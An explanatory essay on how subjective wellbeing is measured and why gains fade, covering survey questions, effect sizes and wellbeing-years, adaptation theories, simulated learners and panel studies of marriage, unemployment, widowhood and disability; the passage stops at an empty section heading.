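# Can Human Wellbeing Be Durably Raised? Adaptation, Interventions and AI Systems

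## What would count as a durable rise in wellbeing?

Subjective wellbeing is how people judge and feel about their own lives. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades, mostly through surveys, and much of their work concerns whether a person or a whole population can become happier and stay that way. Many welcome changes, such as a pay rise, seem to lift people for a while and then lose much of their effect. Researchers looking for something better have tried gratitude lists, acts of kindness, gifts of money, psychotherapy and, more recently, conversation with AI systems. Comparing these requires knowing what the survey answers measure, how big a difference is in ordinary terms, and how to weigh a small lasting gain against a large temporary one.

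### What the surveys measure

Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life. The usual question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and people answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). That wording comes from *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), part of the guidance for national statistics offices from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD recommends this question for surveys with room for only one. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), also from the OECD, reports that close to 90% of member countries were collecting answers to it or a similar question by 2023. The polling company Gallup uses a similar measure called the Cantril ladder, in which people imagine a ladder from the worst possible life (0) to the best possible life (10) and name the rung they stand on.

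Affect means pleasant and unpleasant feelings over moments or days. A typical question is "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?", answered from 0 to 10. The OECD advises asking about good and bad feelings separately, since a person can have a lot of both in the same day. A single day may not be typical of a person's life, so the OECD reserves its questions about yesterday for surveys of at least 2,000 people, where unusual days average out.

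Wellbeing can also mean a sense of purpose and good functioning, which researchers often call eudaimonia. People who have it feel that their activities have meaning and that they are competent, free to choose and still growing. The standard question is to what extent people feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. The OECD counts eudaimonia as part of subjective wellbeing, but psychologists who follow Ed Diener's 1984 definition usually reserve that term for life satisfaction and affect.

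These measures don't always improve or worsen together. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a guide for British officials who assess policies, gives the example of a trip to the cinema, which is pleasant but doesn't change life satisfaction. A demanding job may bring both more stress and more purpose. The measures also differ across whole populations. In the last three months of 2025, Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that 4.9% of adults reported low life satisfaction and 3.9% a low sense that what they did was worthwhile, while 23.6% reported high anxiety. Even if every adult with low life satisfaction was also highly anxious, almost four in five highly anxious adults did not report low life satisfaction. *The Inequality of Wellbeing*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar difference over time in Gallup's worldwide polls since 2006, with ladder scores falling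 slightly while negative feelings, especially worry, rose a great deal.

### Three accounts of wellbeing, and why researchers ask people anyway

Which measure matters most depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers have defended three main accounts. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge or achievement, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys them. Suppose a woman is happy in her marriage because she doesn't know that her husband deceives her. A hedonist would see no loss of wellbeing as long as she feels fine. A desire theorist would see one because she wanted a faithful husband and doesn't have one, and so would an objective-list theorist who counts honest relationships among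 the goods. *Converting measures of mental health and wellbeing into WELLBYs* (Dupret, McGuire and colleagues, 2024) pairs affect questions with hedonism, life satisfaction with desire theories and purpose questions with the objective list. The pairings are loose. The deceived wife would report high satisfaction because she wrongly thinks she has what she wants, and a person can feel that a project is worthwhile when it isn't.

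Still, nearly all the evidence consists of what people report about themselves. One reason is that nobody else has access to a person's feelings, or knows as well what that person wants from life. The OECD won't accept answers that one member of a household gives on behalf of another. Goods on an objective list, such as knowledge and friendship, also lack a common unit, so a researcher who wanted to add them up would have to make up the weights. Researchers are also limited to the data available, and few studies measure every component of wellbeing. Dupret and colleagues at the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, call researchers like themselves "data omnivores". Using self-reports to track wellbeing over time assumes that a rating of 7 means roughly the same thing to the same person years later, which some researchers doubt.

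### From effect sizes to points on the scale

Trials use many different questionnaires, so researchers convert the results to a common measure, the effect size, which they write as d (or g, a version with a correction for small samples):

d = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Dupret and colleagues put it at about 2 points on a 0 to 10 scale, a figure they take from Gallup's ladder. An effect size of 0.1 is then 0.2 points, and an effect size of 0.5 is 1 point.

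Becoming widowed or unemployed is associated with an average drop in life satisfaction of 0.7 points, or about 0.35 standard deviations (Cotofan, 2026). The same source, *UK Wellbeing Report*, describes the 0.2-point fall in average British life satisfaction since 2019 as "quite substantial". An effect size of 0.1 would reverse that fall if everyone in the country got it, though a single volunteer in a trial would probably not notice it.

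The conversion is rough. *The Inequality of Wellbeing* gives 2.3 points as the average standard deviation within a country, and using 2.3 instead of 2 would make every converted figure 15% larger. The spread is narrowest in Europe and widest in North America and sub-Saharan Africa, so the same d represents fewer points in Europe. People in trials that admit only those above some threshold of distress may also differ less from one another than the general public do. If so, a given gain in points produces a larger d, and multiplying by 2 overstates the gain. Adding points together also assumes that a move from 3 to 4 is worth as much as one from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same to everybody. HM Treasury lists both as standard assumptions in the field.

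Many trials measure symptoms of depression or anxiety rather than life satisfaction or happiness. In the Happier Lives Institute's analysis of psychotherapy in poorer countries, 225 of 250 effect sizes were based on symptoms. Symptom questionnaires overlap with affect, but they also cover things like appetite, which may influence how a person feels without being a feeling. Dupret and colleagues therefore compared effects on symptoms and on subjective wellbeing for interventions whose evaluators had measured both. For psychotherapy in poorer countries, the effect on subjective wellbeing was 0.07 standard deviations larger than the effect on symptoms. For psychotherapy in rich countries it was 0.08 smaller, though with few studies and a wide margin of error. Averaged over four bodies of evidence, including one on cash transfers, the difference was 0.02. That is close enough to use symptoms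 as a stand-in when no better measure exists, although the two aren't the same and the comparison covered only a handful of interventions from a quick search.

### Why a comparison group is needed

People tend to sign up for help when they feel worse than usual. Suppose a man's life satisfaction fluctuates around 6.5 from month to month, and he joins a happiness course in a bad month, when he would rate it 5. Two months later he is back at 6.5. In a before-and-after comparison, the course appears to have raised his life satisfaction by 1.5 points, more than twice the drop that goes with losing a job, but it may have done nothing.

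The remedy is to assign volunteers at random either to the course or to a comparison group. Both groups then contain about the same number of people who would have recovered anyway, so the difference between the groups at the end is the effect of the course. The comparison also accounts for changes that affect everyone. If a programme's members stayed level while the British average fell by 0.2 points, a before-and-after measurement would show no benefit, even though the members ended 0.2 points higher than they would have without the programme.

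*Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* (Bergsma, Buijt and Veenhoven, 2020) gathered 61 reports on happiness training and found that 96% of the studies showed a gain, though results were more mixed in studies with control groups. The type of control group also matters. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, whereas people given a neutral task of the same length share the treated group's expectation that something might help. Waiting lists also make it harder to test whether gains last, because the people on them usually get the treatment once the trial ends, leaving no untreated group for later comparison.

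### Size multiplied by duration

Measuring a durable rise requires both the effect size at the end of a trial and how long the gain lasts. Economists combine the two in the wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. The Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* gives the example of someone who goes from 5 to 6, stays there for a year and then drops back to 5, gaining one wellbeing-year. Britain's Treasury has included the unit in its guidance since 2021, and New Zealand's since 2022.

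Few gains end as neatly as that. Most shrink bit by bit, and the total is then the area under the curve. Consider an exercise that produces a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.4 points, which halves every three months. After t years the remaining gain is 0.4 × 2^(−4t) points, and adding it up over all future time gives

0.4 ÷ (4 × ln 2) ≈ 0.14 wellbeing-years.

A change half as large, 0.1 standard deviations or 0.2 points, that holds steady for ten years produces 0.2 × 10 = 2 wellbeing-years, about fourteen times as much.

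| Time since the start | Fading gain: points now | Fading gain: total so far | Steady gain: points now | Steady gain: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 6 months | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 year | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 years | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

A researcher who measured both groups on the first day would find the fading gain twice as large. At three months the two would look equal. The steady gain's total becomes larger only after about seven months, when many trials have stopped measuring. If a study of the steady gain stopped after one year, it would cover only 0.2 of the 2 wellbeing-years, and the rest would be extrapolation. Published totals have this weakness because analysts such as Dupret and colleagues have to fit a curve to whatever follow-up measurements exist and assume how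 it continues. Economists may also give later years less weight, but at the Treasury's rate for wellbeing, 1.5% a year, the steady gain comes to about 1.9 instead of 2, which hardly changes the comparison.

A total doesn't show how large a gain was or how long it lasted. A gain of two points for a single year also comes to 2 wellbeing-years, and few people would call that a durable rise. So it helps to report size and duration separately, next to the total.

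### Adaptation, baselines and set points

Adaptation occurs when a change continues but its effect on wellbeing shrinks. A worker who enjoys a raise for some months and then feels no better than before, while still earning the higher salary, has adapted. Someone who stops writing a weekly gratitude list and slips back has not adapted, because the change ended. Wellbeing can rise and fall in the same way in both cases, but only the person who stopped the list has an obvious thing to try, which is starting it again.

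A person's baseline is the level around which their wellbeing moves over years. Set point theory holds that this baseline is fixed, largely by inheritance, so people return to it whatever happens to them. The theory grew out of a 1971 essay by the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) recounts their proposal that people judge each new experience against a neutral level set by their earlier experiences. In their view, good fortune raises the neutral level, the satisfaction fades, and only a constant stream of new good things could keep anyone above it. They called this the hedonic treadmill and wrote that pleasure, as a goal, is "an ever-receding illusion". In their version everyone returns to neutral. Later theorists proposed that each person has their own level, usually on the happy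 side of neutral, and linked it to personality and genes.

Luhmann and Intelisano describe the now widely accepted view that most people's wellbeing is stable most of the time, but that large, lasting changes do occur. For some decades, many researchers had thought that no policy or exercise could raise wellbeing for long, because people would return to their earlier level. They changed their minds in the 2000s, after a series of studies followed the same people for years through marriage, widowhood, divorce and unemployment, and found that some of them did not return to that level.

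## Why do people get used to changes?

### A standard that moves

Brickman and Campbell borrowed the idea behind the hedonic treadmill from research on the senses. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against an "adaptation level", the point at which it feels neutral. He calculated this level as a weighted geometric mean of the similar stimuli a person has experienced. If each past stimulus counts equally, someone who has lifted 1 kg and 4 kg has an adaptation level of 2 kg, so a 3 kg parcel feels heavy. Once they have also lifted 16 kg, the level rises to 4 kg and the same parcel feels light.

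Brickman and Campbell thought that pleasure works the same way. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, the pair had in mind comparisons with a person's own past, with other parts of that person's life, and with other people. Someone who earns more than last year can still be disappointed if their colleagues earn more than they do. Brickman and Campbell also concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because nearly everything afterwards exceeds a low standard.

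The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory leaves more room for lasting gains. In this theory, people judge an experience by where it falls between the worst and best they have known, and by how many past experiences it beats. If someone rates four dinners 8 out of 10 and one dinner 2, their average rating is 80% of the way from the worst to the best. With four dinners rated 2 and one rated 8, it is only 20% of the way. If people judged by range alone, many good days with an occasional bad one would therefore seem better than many bad days with an occasional treat, and the advantage need not fade. Judging by rank mostly removes this advantage, because in any life an experience beats, on average, about half of the others.

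People's aspirations can also rise. An aspiration is what a person would now need to be content, whereas an adaptation level reflects what they have had. Clark (2015), in *Adaptation and the Easterlin Paradox*, describes how economists at Leyden measured aspirations by asking people which incomes they would call "excellent", "good", "sufficient" or "bad". People who had earned more in the past named higher figures. In the economists' European data, this rise in aspirations offset about 60% of an increase in household income within about two years. Because the questions were about incomes rather than feelings, the answers are good evidence that standards rise but weaker evidence that this changes how people feel.

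Comparison with other people is harder to study because researchers rarely know whom people compare themselves with. Clark points out that a person has only one past but may look to friends, neighbours or a partner for comparison. In a European survey, most people who compared incomes said they did so with colleagues. For them, a raise for the whole office increases both their own income and the incomes they compare it with, so its benefit may be small from the first day, even if nobody has got used to it.

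### The closing gap

A simple model shows what a moving standard does to a gain over time. Measure circumstances and the standard in points of life satisfaction, and suppose that

wellbeing = baseline + (circumstances − standard)

next year's standard = this year's standard + k × (circumstances − this year's standard).

The number k is the share of the gap between a person's circumstances and their standard that closes each year. Suppose the two start out equal, and the circumstances then improve by 2 points and stay there. With k = 0.3, wellbeing is 2 points above the baseline in the first year. The standard then rises by 0.6, which leaves a gain of 1.4 in the second year. The gain keeps shrinking by 30% a year, so in year n it is 2 × 0.7^(n−1) points. It halves about every two years, and its total over all future years is 2 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 6.7 wellbeing-years.

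Some improvements may also have benefits that don't depend on comparison. A person freed from constant pain might feel better even after forgetting what the pain was like. Suppose a quarter of the 2-point gain lasts for this reason and the rest fades as before. The gain in year n is then 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.7^(n−1) points.

| Year | Gain that fades fully | Total wellbeing-years | Gain that fades in part | Total wellbeing-years |
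|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 3.40 | 1.55 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4.38 | 1.24 | 4.79 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 5.55 | 0.86 | 6.66 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 6.48 | 0.56 | 9.86 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 6.67 | 0.50 | 20.00 |

The two gains differ by only 0.15 points in the second year, but after thirty years the partly lasting one has produced three times as much total wellbeing as the other.

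In the fully fading version, the person needs a further 0.6 points of improvement every year to stay 2 points above the baseline, because their standard rises that fast. If they get no further improvements and the original one ends after ten years, their wellbeing drops to about 1.9 points below the baseline, because their standard has risen by that much. The gap then shrinks by 30% a year.

Economists look for a moving standard by adding last year's income to the equation for this year's wellbeing:

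wellbeing = a × income this year + b × income last year + other influences.

If b is zero, there is no adaptation. If b is negative but smaller in size than a, part of the benefit of a permanent raise fades, and if a and b cancel out, all of it fades within a year. The standard in the model above depends on many earlier years, so a test with a single lag can miss slow adaptation. Clark notes that researchers add further lags when they suspect that adaptation takes longer.

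### Events that people have explained

Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *Explaining Away*, propose a mechanism for adaptation that doesn't depend on a shifting standard of comparison. In their account, people attend to events that matter to them and that they don't yet understand. They react emotionally, try to make sense of the event and, if they succeed, think about it less and feel less when they do. Making sense of an event includes working out its implications as well as its cause. A student who does unexpectedly well in algebra, for example, has to work out what the grade implies about her and what she might now do with her life. Her pleasure lasts longer than that of a student who has always been good at maths and has nothing to work out.

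This account predicts that people will enjoy a good event for longer if something stops them from understanding it. Wilson, Gilbert and two colleagues tested the idea with *Rudy*, a film about a real man who achieves his dream of playing college football. Participants watched it and then read two equally cheerful accounts of his later life. Only some were told which account was true. Both groups were in a similarly good mood at first, but five minutes later those who hadn't been told were happier and reported having thought more about the accounts. In a library, the researchers handed out cards with a dollar coin attached. All the cards had the same vague text, but some also had the headings "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?", which made the gift seem explained. Five minutes later, people with those cards were in a worse mood than the others. In an experiment with presents, students who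 knew they would get one of their two favourites, but not which, stayed in a good mood longer than students who knew they would get both.

These effects lasted for minutes. As evidence over longer periods, Wilson and Gilbert point to people who took a genetic test for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. A year later, people who got good news and people who got bad news had both returned to their earlier levels of wellbeing, while those with inconclusive results were worse off than either group. That fits the theory, but people with inconclusive results also had a practical problem, since they couldn't plan for either future. The researchers also couldn't assign the results at random.

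### Variety and appreciation

In *The Challenge of Staying Happier*, the psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Sonja Lyubomirsky (2012) describe two routes by which a gain in wellbeing erodes, fading emotions and rising aspirations, and ask what might slow both. Suppose a woman joins a choir. At first it brings her new friends and new music, and each rehearsal lifts her mood. On the first route, the rehearsals become routine and produce fewer pleasant emotions. On the second, she still enjoys them as much but has come to expect them, and now wants a solo.

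Variety and appreciation are supposed to slow this adaptation. In a choir, new pieces and new singers provide variety, so the good moments continue. Appreciation means continuing to notice the change. In *Hedonic Adaptation to Positive and Negative Experiences*, Lyubomirsky describes this as remembering that the change might never have happened and may not last. A singer who remembers her lonely evenings before she joined the choir is less likely to take it for granted.

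Some of the evidence comes from comparing things people do with things they have. In the first study of *Achieving Sustainable Gains in Happiness* (2006), Sheldon and Lyubomirsky found that people reported adapting less to changes in their activities than to changes in their circumstances. Activities usually offer more variety than circumstances such as a bigger flat. Van Boven and Gilovich found in 2003 that experiences such as holidays and restaurant meals made people happier than possessions of the same price, which Wilson and Gilbert also attribute to variety. Both comparisons are indirect, because activities and experiences differ from circumstances and possessions in other ways, including the company they bring. People's reports of how far they have adapted also depend on their memory of how they used to feel.

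Lyubomirsky defines adaptation as a response only to something constant or repeated, so a homeowner who adds a tennis court starts a new process of adaptation. A choir that keeps changing would then be a series of small new events, and the effect of each may fade as fast as that of any other event. The practical advice is much the same under this definition, but the effort is ongoing because someone has to keep supplying the novelty.

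### Happiness from one minute to the next

The accounts so far are mostly verbal. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, fitted an equation to people's happiness as they gambled for small sums. On each trial a person chose between a safe amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three trials they rated how happy they were at that moment, on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100. The equation is

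happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j),

where each sum runs over all trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took the safe option. EV is the expected value, the average payout of a gamble they chose. RPE is the reward prediction error, or surprise, which is the outcome minus the expected value. Each w is a weight that shows how strongly that influence affects the person, and w₀ is a constant, which the researchers behind *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treat as a person's baseline mood. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less.

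Suppose a gamble pays £2 or nothing, with equal odds. Its expected value is £1, so winning is a surprise of +£1 and getting nothing is a surprise of −£1. If the gamble is instead to lose £2 or nothing, its expected value is −£1, so losing nothing is a surprise of +£1. The equation therefore predicts that the same £0 outcome lowers happiness in the first gamble and raises it in the second.

In the first experiment, 26 participants completed 150 trials in a brain scanner. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise. It averaged 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The equation accounted for about 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. All three weights were positive, and the average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a reward from five trials earlier had 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect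 of one just received.

To check whether participants had lost track of their winnings, Rutledge and colleagues ran the task with 22 people who could see their total throughout, and got similar results. In another version, with 21 people, they hid half of the gambles' outcomes. Choosing a promising gamble made people happier even when they never learned how it ended. When they did see the outcome, a high expectation reduced the surprise, which lowered their happiness by more than the expectation had raised it. The same pattern appeared in a phone game, where 18,420 unpaid players made more than 200,000 ratings. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021), which mostly confirmed the results.

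The equation mainly describes how people forget rewards that are over, whereas the hedonic treadmill is about getting used to changes that last. In the equation, a safe £1 on every trial adds w₁ × (1 + 0.61 + 0.61² + …), or about 2.6 × w₁, to happiness for as long as the payments continue. Only the effects of surprises average out to zero. For the gain from steady payments to disappear, people would have to compare the payments with what they had come to expect. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that expectations would update in this way if rewards changed permanently, but in their task the odds never changed.

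Later experiments complicate the role of rewards. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. People's happiness followed errors in their predictions of how likely a reward was, not errors in their predictions of how much they would receive. Happiness also depends on what other people receive. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) found that unequal outcomes lowered players' happiness on average, whether they received more or less than their partner.

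### Why evolution might favour adaptation

A creature that stays pleased with a good meal forever has little reason to look for the next one. The economists Rayo and Becker (2007) make this argument mathematically in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*. They model happiness as a measuring instrument that evolved to help people choose between actions. The instrument has two limits. The brain can only produce happiness between a lowest and a highest level, and people can't tell two options apart if they expect nearly the same happiness from each.

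Imagine a forager whose happiness runs from 0 to 10 and who can't notice differences smaller than half a point. If that scale covers harvests from 0 to 100 baskets evenly, each extra basket is worth 0.1 points, so she can't tell a valley that yields 22 baskets from one that yields 20. If the scale covers only harvests from 16 to 26 baskets, each basket is worth a full point and the better valley is obvious. But then the scale has to move when conditions change, because in a year when good valleys yield 60 baskets, a scale that stops at 26 would make them all feel equally wonderful. Rayo and Becker's 2005 draft compares this shift in the scale to an eye adjusting to the light.

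The best design in their basic model makes happiness jump from its minimum to its maximum at a single threshold, which equals the harvest the forager should expect if she makes the best choice available. If her luck or talent carries over from one year to the next, last year's harvest is the best guide to this year's, and it becomes the threshold. Happiness then depends only on whether this year's luck is good or bad, so its long-run average is the same for rich and poor foragers.

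The same reasoning explains why people compare themselves with others. A drought can cause a poor harvest, and a forager can check whether it did by looking at her neighbours' harvests. Subtracting their average from hers removes the effect of the weather and leaves a better measure of her own choices. If she also compares her harvest with her own past harvests, she ends up comparing the change in hers with the change in theirs. She is then unhappy for a while when a neighbour suddenly gets rich, but not because a neighbour has always been richer.

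The draft also considers arranging for income to rise over a person's life. If people judge their income against a standard that simply follows their past income, a rising path keeps producing gains, and a tax policy that created one might increase happiness in the long run. If the standard is instead their best forecast of their income, they will expect the rise and the benefit will disappear.

The argument shows that adaptation would be useful to a creature with these limits, but not that human adaptation arose for this reason. Lyubomirsky mentions two other possible reasons: long periods of strong emotion can harm the body, and people need their attention free for new dangers and opportunities.

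### What simulated learners gained and lost

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked a related question by simulation. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most of their agents lived on a grid of squares and had to find food. The researchers scored each agent by the food it collected, but they let it learn from a "subjective" reward with up to three parts:

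subjective reward = w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expectation) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration).

The second part produces habituation because the agent's expectation comes from its own experience and rises as that experience improves. The third part compares the reward with an aspiration level the researchers chose. They searched for the weights and aspiration levels that led the agent to get the most food.

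On a small grid where the food stayed in one place, an agent that learned only from the food itself scored about 1,322 on average, while an agent that only compared its reward with an aspiration scored 2,097. The second agent did better because an empty square fell short of its high aspiration, so it marked the square as bad and moved on to one it hadn't tried. The first agent wandered at random until it found food.

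Habituation helped when the food moved from time to time. In that setting, the agent that learned only from food scored 840, the one with aspirations scored 2,669, and the one with both aspirations and expectations scored 2,846. The first agent valued the old food square so highly that it took a very long time to give up on it. The agent with expectations valued the square less, was more disappointed when the food vanished, and left sooner.

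Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a crude stand-in for happiness, and by that measure the agents that collected the most food generally led moderately unhappy lives. Agents with very low aspirations were content and those with very high ones were miserable, but both were unsuccessful. On a larger grid, some agents with a fixed aspiration began to avoid the food, because eating it sent them back to squares they had learned to dislike. In a task with ten nearly identical options, comparison made agents unhappier without improving their choices. When the options kept changing, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration at every step, which produced the highest score but kept lowering subjective reward.

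Agents can also learn well without dissatisfaction. In one of the stable tasks, a standard algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about each option beat all the comparing agents. The comparing agents seem to have needed dissatisfaction partly because nothing better prompted them to explore. Unlike people, they also didn't choose their own aspirations or compare themselves with one another.

### Which changes should last?

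The accounts make different predictions about which improvements will escape adaptation.

| Account | What should keep its effect |
|---|---|
| Standard set by a person's own past | Circumstances that keep improving |
| Simple comparison with other people | A lasting lead over them |
| Rayo and Becker | Only a run of better results than past results and peers would predict |
| Wilson and Gilbert | Events that stay varied, uncertain or hard to understand |
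| Sheldon and Lyubomirsky | Changes that bring varied experiences and that people go on appreciating |
| The 2014 equation of Rutledge and colleagues, taken literally | Any steady stream of rewards |

These explanations make different predictions about variety. In the closing-gap model, experiences that vary around an unchanged average do no lasting good, because the days above the standard and the days below it cancel out. Both pairs of psychologists expect variety to help. Wilson and Gilbert cite some evidence that irregularity slows adaptation to unpleasant experiences. People adapted to predictable sounds, but residents near a new highway found its irregular noise no less annoying after 16 months than after 4. If people's standard tracked only the average loudness, they would have adapted to both.

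The accounts also differ on how certainty affects mood. In an experiment by Whitchurch, Wilson and Gilbert, participants took a test for a fictitious hormone that supposedly helped people work under pressure. Those told that their positive result was 70% reliable were in a better mood than those told that they definitely had the hormone. The Rutledge equation would suggest the reverse, since a 70% chance of something good has a lower expected value than the thing itself. Participants may have reacted this way because they had little to lose. Without the hormone they would be no worse off than before, and Wilson and Gilbert expect uncertainty to make people feel worse when the alternative is bad.

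Researchers disagree about whether thinking about good fortune helps people stay happier. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky recommend keeping a welcome change in mind. Wilson and Gilbert would warn that people who work out exactly why it happened will enjoy it less. These views are compatible if appreciation means remembering that things could have gone otherwise, which keeps the event surprising. A gratitude exercise that asked people to list the causes of their good fortune might make it less surprising and so less enjoyable.

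Finally, the closing-gap model uses the same rate of adaptation for gains and losses, but people may adapt to losses more slowly. Lyubomirsky describes a diary study in which students still felt worse the day after a bad day, but no longer felt better the day after a good one. If larger changes follow the same pattern, k is smaller for losses than for gains, and removing a source of misery could do more lasting good than adding a source of pleasure with the same initial effect.

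## Which life changes last, and which fade?

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the hedonic treadmill comes from a small study. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 major lottery winners with a comparison group of 22 people who hadn't won and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and they took less pleasure in several everyday events. The accident victims were less happy than both other groups but still rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale. Many readers concluded that people recover quickly from almost anything.

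The numbers don't support that. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that the accident victims were 0.75 standard deviations below the comparison group. That is about 1.5 points on a 0 to 10 scale, more than the average drop that goes with widowhood or losing a job. Scoring above the midpoint isn't much evidence of recovery either, because nearly everyone does. In a large German survey, only about 7% of life satisfaction ratings are below 5.

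The result for the winners depends heavily on the small sample. With 22 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations, or 1.2 points, to be statistically significant. If winning had raised happiness by 0.6 points, a study this small would have detected the gain only about one time in six. Clark notes that the winners did score higher than the others, though not significantly, and that later lottery studies with better data found gains.

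The researchers also had no measurements from before the wins and the accidents. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) suggests that outgoing people may be more exposed to the activities that cause spinal injuries. If so, the victims had been happier than average before their accidents, and had lost more happiness than the comparison shows.

### Following the same people for years

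In a panel survey, interviewers go back to the same people every year. Some of those people will marry, lose a job or fall ill along the way, and researchers then have ratings from both before and after the event. The German panel has asked about life satisfaction every year since 1984. Clark and colleagues took its first twenty years, which contain more than 130,000 yearly answers from West Germans aged 16 to 60, and estimated an equation of this form:

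life satisfaction = the person's usual level + θ₀ × (became unemployed in the past year) + θ₁ × (1–2 years ago) + … + θ₅ × (5 or more years ago) + other influences.

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. If all the θs are about the same, people don't adapt to unemployment. If the later ones are close to zero, they adapt completely. The equation includes each person's usual level, so it compares people with themselves, and the results aren't skewed if gloomy people lose their jobs more often. It also follows people only while they remain unemployed, because someone who cheers up after finding work hasn't adapted to unemployment.

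Studies using panel data can still go wrong in several ways. For example, life satisfaction can change before an event because people anticipate it. In the German data, men are already 0.49 points below their usual level in the year before a divorce, and only 0.07 below it in the year after. A study that used the year before as its baseline would find that divorce raises men's life satisfaction by about 0.4 points. It would also find that marriage has no effect, because men are 0.32 points above their usual level in the year before the wedding and 0.31 above it in the year after.

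A person's usual level of wellbeing may change for reasons other than the life event being studied, so panel studies need a comparison group as much as trials do. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 2012 study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas in which married people returned to their old level of wellbeing. A matched group of unmarried people declined over the same years, so the married people stayed above them. Clark and colleagues adjust for age only in ten-year bands, which may be too coarse to detect such a decline.

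The unhappiest people may also be the most likely to drop out of surveys. If 100 people lose a partner, and five years later 80 have recovered and 20 are still 2 points down, the average loss is 0.4 points. But if half of those 20 have stopped answering, the average loss among the remaining 90 is only 0.22 points. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't deal with this.

### What the German panel found

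Clark and colleagues looked at six events and found full adaptation to all of them except unemployment. Men were 0.76 points down in their first year of unemployment, 0.78 in the second and 0.85 in the fifth. These figures understate the harm of losing a job, because they compare unemployment with being outside the labour force, as students and homemakers are. Having a job put men 0.23 points above that baseline, so a man who went from work to unemployment lost about 1 point. That excludes the effect of lost income, because the equation holds household income constant. Women lost about half a point and seemed to recover after about four years.

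The estimates for long unemployment depend on very few people, with only 39 observations of men in their fifth year of unemployment, compared with 1,089 in their first. Better support comes from an earlier paper in which Clark studied unemployment in the German panel, its British counterpart and a European one, and concluded that it "starts off bad and stays bad".

Being laid off had a smaller and shorter effect than staying out of work. Men scored about 0.2 points lower for two years, and women 0.14 points lower for one.

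The death of a spouse caused the largest immediate drop, about 1 point for both sexes. A year later, women were still 0.3 points down, but by the third year this gap had closed. Women's life satisfaction had already fallen by half a point in the year before the death, probably because many of them were caring for a dying husband. After five years or more, widows and widowers were 0.3 points above the reference level, which was that of never having married. Life satisfaction during marriage was almost 0.2 points above the same level, so they were only about 0.1 points more satisfied than in their married years.

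Marriage raised wellbeing by 0.3 to 0.4 points in the first year, 0.1 to 0.2 in the second, and nothing after that. Richard Lucas, a psychologist who worked on many of these studies, also found that the boost disappeared within a couple of years in German and British data, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. Men get most of the benefit before the wedding. Their yearly gains add up to 0.75 wellbeing-years over the four years before it and 0.52 over the five years after. Five years of unemployment reduces a man's total by 3.6 wellbeing-years.

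A new child raised women's life satisfaction by 0.18 points in the first year and hardly changed men's. Both sexes were then up to 0.2 points below their usual level until the child was about five.

The studies disagree most about divorce. Clark and colleagues found that people had recovered by the first year and were well above the reference level after five years. Lucas, using a different statistical method on the same German panel, found only partial recovery, while Gardner and Oswald found more than full recovery in Britain. The date from which researchers start counting may be part of the problem. In the German data, people who had separated but not yet divorced were 0.3 to 0.4 points below their level when single, whereas divorced people were at that level or slightly above it, so much of the harm may be over by the time a divorce is final.

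Disability has the strongest evidence of a permanent effect besides unemployment. Luhmann and Intelisano list it among the events after which people don't, on average, return to their earlier level, and Lucas found lasting losses in two national panels. Clark and colleagues didn't study disability as an event, but we can get an idea of the effect's size from their regressions. People's life satisfaction was 0.8 to 0.9 points lower in years when they had major health problems than in years when they had none. Some of that gap may arise because unhappy people take a darker view of their health.

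### Life satisfaction and feelings

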